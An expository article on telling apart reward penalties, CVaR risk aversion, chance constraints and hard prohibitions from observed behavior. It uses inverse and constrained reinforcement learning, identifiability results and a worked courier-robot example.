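# Telling risk aversion, chance constraints and hard prohibitions apart from behavior

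## Four reasons for avoiding the same danger

Economists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers all try to infer the objective and rules behind the choices a person or machine makes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives examples from several fields: a labor economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist looks for the trade-off between risk and benefit behind physicians' treatments, and an engineer records expert drivers so that a vehicle can learn to drive as they do. In each case, the observer has a log of decisions but cannot directly see the reward behind them.

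People can avoid the same danger for different reasons, so it is hard to infer the motive from avoidance alone. A driver who stays off an icy road may have decided that the minutes saved were not worth the likely damage. Or the driver may give accidents more weight than their odds alone would justify, tolerate a small chance of an accident but judge that the ice exceeds it, or refuse to drive on ice at all. All four motives lead to the same choice here. To predict what the driver will do when the ice is thinner or the trip is more urgent, we need to know which motive was at work.

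### Rewards, costs and limits

Most research on this inference describes behavior with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$. Transition probabilities then give the chance of each possible next state. The action also brings a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's full plan: for every state, the probability of each action. The usual aim is the policy with the highest expected return,

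$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Transition noise, the randomness in what follows an action, matters a good deal here because it includes the chance that the action ends in harm.

An MDP has a single quantity to maximize. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a separate cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ on its expected total. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and states the problem as maximizing $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi)\le d$, where $J_c$ is the expected discounted cost. The cost might be damage or wear. It might also be 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, in which case the expected cost is the probability of failure, apart from discounting. Engineers set such limits for spacecraft docking and for robots that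 can fall over.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when the limit equals the lowest possible cost, which researchers usually set at zero. With a higher limit the constraint is soft, and individual runs may exceed the limit as long as the average cost does not. An agent can therefore meet a soft constraint by randomizing. If the limit is 0.01 harms per trip and a road carries a 5% chance of harm, the agent can meet the limit exactly by taking that road with probability 1/5 on each trip. Optimal policies in a CMDP sometimes randomize for this reason.

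### The four agents

A violation is the harmful event, and the demonstrator is the person or agent being observed. Let $R$ be the total reward from a course of action, and let $V$ equal 1 if a violation occurs and 0 if not.

A penalized-reward agent trades harm off against reward. It maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V]$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty per violation. The same expression appears in constrained optimization, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of the constrained quantity that reproduces the constrained problem's solution.

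A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. One common version minimizes $\mathrm{CVaR}(L)$, where the loss $L=kV-R$ is $k$ per violation minus the reward. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst $x\%$ of outcomes, for a chosen $x$. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced a practical way to minimize it for investment portfolios, and it is now used well beyond finance.

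Suppose that 5 of 100 deliveries end in a harm with a loss of 10 units, and the other 95 have no loss. The average loss is 0.5. The CVaR over the worst 10% is the average of the ten largest losses: five of 10 and five of 0, which gives 5. The cutoff falls within the block of 95 harmless deliveries, which is where people make mistakes. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that CVaR is not in general the average of all losses beyond a cutoff; with discrete outcomes, one may have to split a block of equal losses and count only part of it. Averaging only the harmful deliveries would wrongly give 10, and averaging all losses at or above the cutoff would wrongly give 0.5.

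A CVaR level of 0.9 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's notation is a level of 0.1 for writers who state the share of worst outcomes they average over. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), which models the demonstrator as an agent with a risk measure of this family, uses the second convention, so a level of 1 covers every outcome and gives the expected loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model risk aversion without CVaR. They use a utility function of the total reward that flattens out as the total grows, so a chance of a very large return attracts the agent less than its expected value would suggest.

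The remaining two agents have limits rather than weights. An agent with a chance constraint maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R]$ subject to $P(V=1)\le\delta$, and within that limit it pursues reward freely. An agent with a hard prohibition maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R]$ subject to $P(V=1)=0$, so it accepts no known chance of a violation, whatever the reward.

### A courier with two routes

A courier robot can reach its customer by a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut earns $g$ more than the detour, but it causes a harm, such as knocking over a pedestrian, with probability $p$, while the detour never causes harm. The robot collects the extra $g$ whether or not harm occurs. Both the robot and the observer know $g$ and $p$ before the trip starts. We call $g$ the stakes, meaning the reward the robot gives up by taking the detour. Each trip involves only one decision, so discounting plays no part. If the robot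 ranks the two routes equally, it takes the detour.

Agent A counts each harm as a loss of 100. The shortcut is worth $g-100p$ more to it than the detour, so it takes the shortcut when $g>100p$.

Agent B counts a harm as a loss of 10 and minimizes CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. Harms make up a fraction $p/0.1$ of that worst tenth when $p$ is below 0.1, and all of it when $p$ is 0.1 or more. The sure gain $g$ lowers the CVaR by $g$. Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, list this property, which they call translation, among the axioms of a coherent risk measure, and they use such measures to steer a simulated underwater vehicle that risks destruction at every step. The courier's shortcut has a CVaR of $10\min(p/0.1,\,1)-g$ and the detour has a CVaR of 0, so B takes the shortcut when $g>10\min(p/0.1,\,1)$. For any $p$ up to 0.1, that threshold is $100p$,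 the same as A's, because considering only the worst tenth multiplies the weight of a rare harm by ten.

Agent C accepts at most a 1% chance of harm on each trip. The limit applies to the route it drives, so C cannot take a dangerous shortcut occasionally and average the risk over many trips. It takes the shortcut whenever $p\le 0.01$ and $g$ is above zero, however severe the harm would be. Sarykalin and colleagues note that limiting the probability of losses above a given level does not limit the size of those losses, while CVaR takes their size into account. If the harm became twice as severe, B's threshold would double but C's rule would not change.

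Agent D accepts no chance of harm, so it takes the shortcut only if $p=0$. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal version of such a rule, which is a set of state-action pairs that the agent may not choose. For example, a general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h, and a speed limit of 100 km/h then removes everything above it. When every action has a certain result, it is clear which actions the rule excludes. Scobee and Sastry note that the rule can be read in more than one way when results are random. D follows the strictest reading and rejects any action with a known chance of harm.

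Now let the shortcut earn 1 extra unit and carry a 5% chance of harm.

| Agent | Takes the shortcut when | At $p=0.05$, $g=1$ | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, penalized reward | $g>100p$ | 1 is less than 5 | Detour |
| B, risk-averse | $g>10\min(p/0.1,\,1)$ | 1 is less than 5 | Detour |
| C, chance constraint | $p\le 0.01$ and $g>0$ | 5% is more than 1% | Detour |
| D, hard prohibition | $p=0$ and $g>0$ | 5% is more than zero | Detour |

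All four robots take the detour, and they will take it on every trip for as long as these numbers hold.

### Matching the behavior and recovering the reason

Researchers have two main families of methods for working backward from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would make the observed behavior optimal or nearly so. More than one reward function can fit the same behavior. As Scobee and Sastry remark, a reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal. Nontrivial rewards are ambiguous too. Kang shows that adding any bonus for being in a given state, and subtracting the discounted bonus the agent expects in the next state, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. No estimator can distinguish the two rewards from those choices alone. Kang's result concerns an agent that picks better actions more often but not always, so the frequencies of its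 choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. The courier always takes the better route, so its choices show less about how strongly it prefers that route.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints, usually with the reward known. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure on a grid. The algorithm computes the best path without any constraint and compares it with the demonstrated one. Where the demonstrator passed up the better path, the algorithm marks a region of that path as off limits. It then plans again and repeats the process until the two paths agree. Assuming a known reward makes the problem manageable, since many combinations of reward and constraint would otherwise explain the same data. Some recent work relaxes this assumption. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method that learns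 both the constraints a group of experts share and each expert type's own preferences. Even when the reward is known, different sets of constraints can account for the same paths. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the standard remedy of looking for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely.

The courier robot gives up an extra unit of reward by avoiding the shortcut. An observer who uses ICRL with hard constraints concludes that the shortcut is forbidden. An observer who uses IRL with a penalty for harm concludes that the robot's penalty is at least 20 per harm, since $0.05\times 20=1$. Both explanations reproduce every detour. They differ because each observer chose a type of explanation before seeing any trips.

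Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in their entry *Identification* for a dictionary of economics, call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of data. A model is identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. The four couriers are observationally equivalent at $p=0.05$ and $g=1$, so the reason for the detour is not identifiable from trips under those conditions, and a thousand more such trips would not help identify it. A single feature of a model is identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures agree on it, so the courier's route under the observed conditions is identifiable even though the motive is not.

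For some purposes, knowing the route is enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same point about rewards, where ambiguity is harmless if every compatible reward function leads to the same result in use. A company that wants a second robot for the same street at the same $p$ and $g$ can copy the detour without knowing why the first robot takes it. But if $g$ rises to 6 and $p$ stays the same, A and B switch to the shortcut while C and D stay on the detour. A copy of D that uses A's rule would then expose pedestrians to a 5% risk that D would have avoided.

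Liu and colleagues give a deterministic example of the same failure. The shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10. The next shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes it. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 for entering it explains this choice, since the penalty reduces the shortest path's total to 8.5. If the rewards then change so that the second path earns only 8, an agent with the ban still takes that path, but an agent with the penalty goes through the state because 8.5 is more than 8.

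The trouble also arises within a single type of explanation. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all utility functions compatible with the demonstrations the feasible set. They prove that two utility functions in the same feasible set can lead to entirely different policies if either the transition probabilities or the rewards change. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) identifies this kind of ambiguity as the primary obstacle to using learned rewards for purposes such as transferring behavior to a new environment.

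An observer who needs the reason should therefore first identify which explanations fit the demonstrations equally well, since more data of the same kind cannot separate them. The observer should then look for evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is true. This could come from trips with different stakes or a different chance of harm, demonstrations from several environments, a well-chosen question to the demonstrator, or people's judgments of what is acceptable. Some explanations will remain indistinguishable, often because creating the conditions that would separate them is too dangerous or expensive. The observer must then choose a policy without knowing which explanation is true, and weigh how harmful each possible mistake would be.

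## When a reward penalty produces the same behavior as a constraint

Either a ban on the shortcut or a penalty of 20 or more per harm would explain the courier's detours. More generally, under fairly mild conditions, for any limit on expected harm there is a penalty that can lead an agent without the limit to behave just as an agent with it does. But the penalty matches the limit only for one set of rewards and probabilities, and some limits require behavior that no fixed penalty will reliably produce.

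### From a limit to a price

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the standard derivation, which starts by describing a policy through how often it does each thing. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that an agent with policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Researchers call this the occupancy measure. The expected return weights each reward by these counts, and the expected cost does the same with costs:

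$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. These counts also obey linear equations, because an agent acts in a state as many times as it starts or arrives there. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions can therefore be written as a linear program.

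The next step moves the limit $d$ into the objective. For a price $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to minimize $L$ after the agent has picked its policy. If the policy's cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the opponent picks $\lambda=0$ and $L$ equals $J(\pi)$. If the cost is above the limit, the opponent can make $L$ as low as it likes by raising $\lambda$. An agent that expects this opponent will maximize $J(\pi)$ while staying within the limit, which is the constrained problem.

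If the opponent moves first and fixes $\lambda$, then $\lambda d$ is a constant and the agent maximizes $J(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$. This is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, so the agent is a penalized-reward agent. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the value of $\lambda$ that minimizes the highest $L$ the agent can achieve.

The order of moves doesn't affect the value of this game if Slater's condition holds, though it can in other games. The condition requires at least one policy that stays strictly below the limit. Suppose the courier may cause harm on at most 1% of trips on average, with $p=0.05$ and $g=1$ as before. Taking the shortcut on one trip in ten would cause harm on 0.5% of trips, so the condition holds.

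The multiplier is also the rate at which the best attainable reward grows as the limit loosens. Under the 1% limit, the courier can take the shortcut on 20% of its trips, for an average gain of 0.2. Under a 2% limit, it could take the shortcut on 40% of trips and gain 0.4. Raising the limit on harm by 0.01 therefore raises the average gain by 0.2, so $\lambda^*=0.2/0.01=20$. If the limit is so loose that the agent would stay within it even without the constraint, the multiplier is zero.

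### Pricing a chance constraint or a ban

Since $\mathbb{E}[V]=P(V=1)$, a chance constraint is an expected-cost constraint whose cost is 1 when a violation occurs, and the derivation applies without change.

On longer tasks, the expected number of harms can differ from the probability of any harm. A robot with a 0.5% chance of knocking over two people on the same trip, and no other risk, has an expected count of 0.01 harms but a 0.5% chance of any harm. To limit the probability, the designer should penalize only the first violation, which requires recording in the state whether one has already happened. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) generalizes this method by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalizing the reward when the agent breaks the constraint. It handles limits on expected cost, chance constraints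 and limits on CVaR. The designer must also remove discounting, since it would make a late violation count for less than an early one.

A hard prohibition has a finite price too, provided the environment is finite. Let $G$ be the most that any policy can earn over the best harmless policy. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive chance of harm under any deterministic policy, meaning one that never randomizes. A finite environment has finitely many such policies, so $p_{\min}$ is a definite number above zero. A deterministic policy that risks harm gains at most $G$ and pays at least $\lambda p_{\min}$, and it therefore loses to the best harmless policy whenever

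$$\lambda>\frac{G}{p_{\min}}.$$

Randomizing does not change this, because a randomized policy's reward is an average of the rewards of deterministic policies. In the courier example, the ratio is $1/0.05=20$. At a penalty of exactly 20, the two routes tie, and the courier takes the detour only because its tie-breaking rule favors it.

The ratio $G/p_{\min}$ is a safe value for the penalty, but it can be much larger than necessary. Suppose a third route earns 0.1 more than the detour and has a 0.1% chance of harm. Then $G/p_{\min}=1/0.001=1000$, but a penalty just above 100 already rules out both risky routes. The ratio is larger than needed here because it combines the largest gain with the smallest risk, and these belong to different routes.

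No finite penalty works if the agent can keep finding safer versions of the shortcut that still earn the full extra unit. At a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the penalty would have to exceed a million. An infinite penalty avoids this problem, but it is effectively a ban written as a reward. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent overruns its cost budget, with the aim of meeting the constraint almost surely. The 2026 paper's own method adjusts the reward by a bounded amount, because its bounds on lost reward and on violations require the adjustment to be bounded.

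### When the match is exact

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent with a reward penalty behaves identically to one with a constraint. Their demonstrator maximizes $J(\pi)-f(\mu_\pi)$, where $f$ is a convex function of the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, normalized to sum to 1. The usual choice of $f$ is negative entropy, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices, so it takes better actions more often but never stops taking the others. Negative entropy is also strictly convex, which guarantees a single optimal policy.

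If Slater's condition holds and $f$ is strictly convex, the constrained agent and an unconstrained agent with the penalized reward $r-\lambda^*c$ have the same optimal behavior. The constrained solution always maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, and strict convexity makes it the only maximizer. Without strict convexity, the constrained agent's policy is still optimal for the penalized agent, but the penalized agent may have other equally good policies, including some that break the limit.

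The smallest example has one state and two actions. The first action earns 0, the second earns 2, and the agent may take the second with probability at most 3/4. With an entropy weight of 1, an agent without a limit takes the second action with probability $e^x/(1+e^x)$, where $x$ is its advantage in reward. At $x=2$ this is 0.88, which exceeds the limit, so the constrained agent takes it with probability 0.75. A penalized agent does the same when the second action's net advantage is $\ln 3\approx 1.10$, so the penalty, which equals the constraint's multiplier, is $2-1.10\approx 0.90$.

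Now suppose the reward for the second action rises to 3. The constrained agent would take it more often without the cap, but its probability of doing so stays at 0.75. For the penalized agent, the action's net advantage is now about 2.10, so the probability rises to 0.89. If the reward instead falls to 1, the cap no longer affects the constrained agent, but the penalty is still subtracted from the penalized agent's reward.

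| Reward for the second action | Constrained agent | Agent with a fixed penalty of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The fixed penalty is too weak when the temptation grows and too strong when it shrinks. To match the constrained agent's behavior, the penalty would have to be 0 in the first row and 1.90 in the last.

A finite penalty and a hard prohibition produce different behavior when the agent chooses noisily. An entropy bonus keeps the probability of every available action above zero, so no finite penalty stops the agent altogether. With an entropy weight of 1 and a penalty of 100 per harm, the shortcut's net advantage to a courier is $1-5=-4$, and the courier still takes it on 1.8% of trips, whereas a courier under a ban never takes it. An observer can therefore, in principle, tell a finite penalty from a ban without any change in the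 stakes, but may need many trips to see a rare shortcut.

### What has to be known before a reward can transfer

An observer who knows about the cap and sees the second action 75% of the time can infer only that its advantage is at least 1.10. If the observer ignores the cap and runs ordinary IRL, they get an advantage of exactly 1.10, which rules out the true value of 2.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward penalty produces the same behavior as a constraint whenever the constraint's limit binds. They assume the observer knows the costs and limits and is trying to infer the reward, which is the reverse of the usual ICRL setting. Even without limits, the observer could not rule out the state bonuses that Kang describes, which leave every choice unchanged. When a limit binds, the observer can also add any positive multiple of the cost to the reward, and the demonstrator's policy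 will still be optimal. The agent would incur more cost if the limit allowed it, but the observer can't tell how much more.

Their main theorem, which concerns transfer, assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the two conditions above and gives every action some probability, as with an entropy bonus. Then every reward that fits the demonstrations will lead to the right behavior under all nearby transition probabilities and all limits if and only if those rewards differ from the true one by at most a constant. This never happens when the observer places no restrictions on the reward and there is more than one state, because the state bonuses alone prevent it.

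An observer can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by considering only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features. A rank calculation on a matrix then shows whether any combination of those features matches a combination of state bonuses and costs. If none does, the demonstrator's exact behavior determines the reward uniquely. For the courier, this condition fails if "harm to a pedestrian" is one of the reward features, because a penalty on harm then has the same form as the cost that the constraint limits. An observer who wants to allow for both a penalty and a constraint needs other evidence.

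Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells, where a move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random neighboring cell. Two cells carry a reward of 0.5, and the agent may spend at most 2% of its time in each of two marked regions. They compared IRL that accounts for these limits with IRL that leaves them out, and gave both the expert's exact behavior to rule out sampling error. Then they removed the limits and measured how far each learned reward fell short of the expert's return.

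With features only for the 20 boundary cells, which pass the rank check, IRL that knew the limits recovered the reward almost perfectly and had a negligible shortfall, while IRL that ignored them fell short by 0.29. With a feature for every cell, which fails the check, the shortfall was 0.0017 for IRL that knew the limits and 0.59 for IRL that ignored them. The version that fell short by 0.59 had come within about 0.01 of the expert's return under the original limits, so an evaluation under those limits would have revealed little of the shortfall.

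More demonstrations help an observer match the expert's performance, but they don't show which of the matching rewards is the true one. The paper also bounds the number of trajectories an observer needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return. The number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ but only with the logarithm of the number of features. For 36 features with values of at most 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 23,000 trajectories. This guarantee applies only under the original transition probabilities and limits. In the experiments, as the data grew from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, the error in the learned policy shrank toward zero for the method that knew the limits but stayed large for the method that ignored them.

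### Learning a constraint with ordinary IRL

Some researchers use the match between penalties and constraints to make constraint inference simpler. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a common formulation of ICRL in which the reward $r$ is known and the algorithm looks for a cost $c$ and a multiplier $\lambda$:

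$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $J(\pi,f)$ is the return of $\pi$ under reward $f$. The algorithm looks for a cost function under which the demonstrator compares as favorably as possible with the best competing policy. This requires three nested optimizations, which are hard to run together.

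The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the set of candidate costs is a convex cone, so that any positive multiple of a candidate is also a candidate, the algorithm can absorb $\lambda$ into $c$ and drop one of the three loops. The remaining problem is IRL with a known reward and a learned correction. Earlier methods often passed the cost through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so the network could not represent a cost of 20. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post on the method, explains that a bounded output of this kind breaks the cone condition.

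Hugessen and colleagues compared the simpler method, plain IRL, with MECL, an ICRL method that solves a constrained problem in its inner loop. They used five simulated robots, including a walker and an inverted pendulum, whose constraints mostly restrict horizontal position. They recorded the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. Plain IRL had fewer violations than MECL on three of four summary statistics, with no consistent difference in reward. A tuned version also beat MECL on all four statistics for reward. When the researchers made 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations for one robot violating trajectories, both methods kept violations near zero, and the tuned version's advantage in reward was statistically significant only at 20%.

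The results varied a lot across the five runs per setting, and the two methods used different learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that IRL is better in general. The driving test in *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* also gave modest but encouraging results. A small simulated car was given speed as its known reward and learned lane-keeping from demonstrations. On the larger track, it spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a car trained on speed alone. A physical robot with the same kind of policy, trained on a smaller loop, managed a few turns of a real loop.

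These are good reasons to use IRL as a tool for finding costs. They are weak evidence about the demonstrator's motive, because the benchmarks train and test on the same task, where a penalty and a constraint can produce the same behavior. Hugessen and colleagues argue that nothing is lost in transfer, since a user can impose the learned cost as a constraint on a new task and find a new multiplier there. This is true of the shape of the cost, but the user still has to decide to treat it as a constraint and choose the limit. For example, the method could learn a cost for the shortcut from the courier's detours. If the user then sets the limit at the expected cost of the detours, which is zero, the result is a copy of agent D, even if the observed robot was agent A.

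### Limits that require randomizing

No penalty reliably reproduces the courier's behavior under the policy-wide limit of 1%. When the penalty equals the multiplier of 20, the two routes tie, so the penalized courier is indifferent between them. Taking the shortcut on 20% of trips, as the constrained courier does, is then optimal, but so is never taking it or always taking it, and always taking it would cause harm on 5% of trips. The penalized courier always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 20 and never does if it is above 20. If $g$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the constrained courier still takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, but a courier with a penalty of 20 now gains 0.1 on average from each shortcut and takes it every time.

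*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general argument. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, so if maximizing $r-\lambda^*c$ were enough to solve a CMDP, some deterministic policy would solve it. But in some CMDPs every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomized one. In one version of the post's two-state example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and otherwise on the right, and only the first step counts. On the right it earns 1 on each of two scores. On the left it can stay and earn nothing, or move right for 1 on the first score and $-1$ on the second. It has to maximize the first score while keeping the average of the second at or above zero. The best policy moves right from the left with probability 0.25 and averages 0.4 on the first score. The best deterministic policy that meets the requirement never moves and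 averages 0.2.

The post uses this example against a strong reading of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. It also reports a result from Altman's book that is useful to an observer: a CMDP with $n$ constraints always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most $n$ states, so with one constraint the policy needs to randomize in at most one state.

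The problem also arises in ordinary tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible of the rest at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task. With fixed weights on time in each region, the agent either returns to base whenever it can or stays in whichever region has the larger weight. If both weights equal 1, the same as the weight on the base, every policy is equally good. These failures occur even though the constrained problem and its penalized version have the same optimal value.

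Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the task by letting the penalty change. The agent's state includes its multipliers, which rise when it falls behind on a requirement and fall when it is ahead. A courier could do the same by raising its penalty by 100 times the amount by which a trip's chance of harm exceeds 1%, and lowering it in the same way when the trip is safer. Each shortcut then adds 4 to the penalty and each detour subtracts 1. Starting from 19, the courier takes the shortcut, which raises the penalty to 23. It then takes four detours, which bring the penalty back to 19, and takes the shortcut again. With one shortcut in every five trips, it meets the limit exactly without randomizing. An observer trying to fit a fixed penalty would find it above 20 on some trips and below 20 on others, and the dependence on recent trips would be evidence of a budget.

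Hugessen and colleagues state that, given the optimal multiplier, one can solve a constrained MDP exactly by solving the penalized one. The 2020 post calls this inference seriously flawed, and the counterexample shows that it can fail. But the learning algorithm in the 2024 experiments includes an entropy bonus, and with such a bonus the exact match of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour applies.

With an entropy weight of 1 and a penalty of about 47.7, a noisy courier takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, with no ties. Raising $g$ to 1.1 increases that share only to 21.6%, whereas the same change made the exact optimizer jump to 100%. The counterexample therefore applies most strongly to software planners that optimize exactly. For people and other noisy demonstrators, the penalty matches the constraint more closely, so the two explanations are harder to separate, although a large enough change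 in $g$ still separates them. At $g=3$, the noisy courier takes the shortcut on 65% of trips under the penalty and 20% under the limit.

### A check for a given problem

Anyone with a model of the task can find out whether a penalty and a limit are interchangeable in it.

1. Look for a policy that meets the limit with room to spare. A ban leaves no such room, so for a ban in a finite environment compute $G/p_{\min}$ instead, and use a penalty above it.
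2. Solve the constrained problem and note both the policy and the multiplier. Most linear-programming software reports the two together.
3. Solve the unconstrained problem with reward $r-\lambda^*c$ and look for ties. If the optimal policy is unique, the two agents behave alike under these conditions. If the constrained policy has to randomize and the agent has no entropy bonus or similar noise, there will be ties.
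4. Keep the penalty fixed, put in the rewards and probabilities of the situation where the copy will work, and solve both problems again. Compare the chances of harm as well as the rewards.

For a small problem, a sketch can help show when a penalty and a constraint produce the same behavior. Each deterministic policy is a point, with its chance of harm on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis, and a string stretches over the top of the points. A penalized agent without noise picks a corner of the string, determined by the penalty. An agent with a policy-wide limit picks the highest place on the string that the limit allows, which may lie partway between two corners.

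Suppose the courier also has an alley with a 1% chance of harm. If the alley earns 0.4 more than the detour, it forms a corner of the string at the 1% limit. Any penalty between 15 and 40 then makes the alley the unique best choice, and the penalized courier still behaves like the constrained one if the rewards change slightly. If the alley earns only 0.15 more, it lies below the string. A penalized courier prefers it to the detour only when the penalty is under 15, and to the shortcut only when the penalty is over 21.25, so no penalty makes it choose the alley. The courier with a policy-wide limit doesn't use the alley either, because mixing shortcuts with detours earns 0.2 more than the detour alone. But agent C, whose limit applies to each trip, takes the alley every time.

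## When risk aversion produces the same behavior as a penalty or a limit

Agents A and B choose the same route whenever the chance of harm is at most 10%, because B's focus on the worst tenth of outcomes makes up for the smaller loss it assigns to each harm. More generally, suppose an agent counts each harm as a loss of $k$ and minimizes CVaR over a worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. It takes the shortcut when

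$$g>k\,\min(p/\alpha,\,1).$$

Up to $p=\alpha$ the threshold is $(k/\alpha)\,p$, so the agent's choices reveal the ratio $k/\alpha$ but neither number separately. For B the ratio is $10/0.1=100$. Agent A averages over all outcomes, so its share is 1 and its ratio is also 100. Two more agents with the same ratio are easy to construct:

| Loss per harm | Worst share | Extra reward needed at $p=0.01$ | At $p=0.05$ | At $p=0.2$ |
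|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (agent A) | 100% | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 50 | 50% | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 (agent B) | 10% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An observer who sees only trips where the chance of harm is 1% or less cannot tell these four agents apart. To distinguish the first two, the observer would need to see trips where harm is more likely than not.

Choices that involve no harm can also distinguish A from B, because A adds a penalty specifically for harm, while B is averse to bad outcomes of every kind. Suppose one delivery earns 1 for certain and another earns 3 half the time and otherwise nothing. A picks the second, which earns 1.5 on average. B picks the first, because the second earns nothing in the worst tenth of its outcomes.

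### A penalty on losses beyond a threshold

CVaR can be written as the solution to a small minimization problem, which shows how close a risk-averse agent is to one with a penalty. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\Big\{\,t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(L-t)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold $t$, or zero if it doesn't. The lowest $t$ that solves the problem is the value at risk (VaR), the smallest level that losses exceed with probability at most $\alpha$. The original proof assumed that losses vary continuously. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete losses such as the courier's.

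At $p=0.05$ and $g=1$, B loses 9 on 5% of shortcut trips and gains 1 on the rest, which counts as a loss of $-1$. With $t=-1$, only the harmful trips exceed the threshold, each by 10, so the formula gives $-1+10\times0.05\times10=4$. Raising $t$ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts only 0.5 from the second. Lowering $t$ by one unit subtracts 1 from the first term and adds 10 to the second. The best threshold is therefore $-1$, and the shortcut's CVaR is 4. The detour's CVaR is 0, reached at $t=0$. This is lower than the shortcut's, so B takes the detour.

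Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that an agent can find the plan with the lowest CVaR by choosing its plan and the threshold together. Let $t^*$ be the threshold in the best pair. With $t^*$ fixed, B's plan also minimizes the expected loss beyond $t^*$. So in any one environment, B behaves like an agent that maximizes an ordinary expected reward that includes a penalty proportional to losses beyond a fixed threshold.

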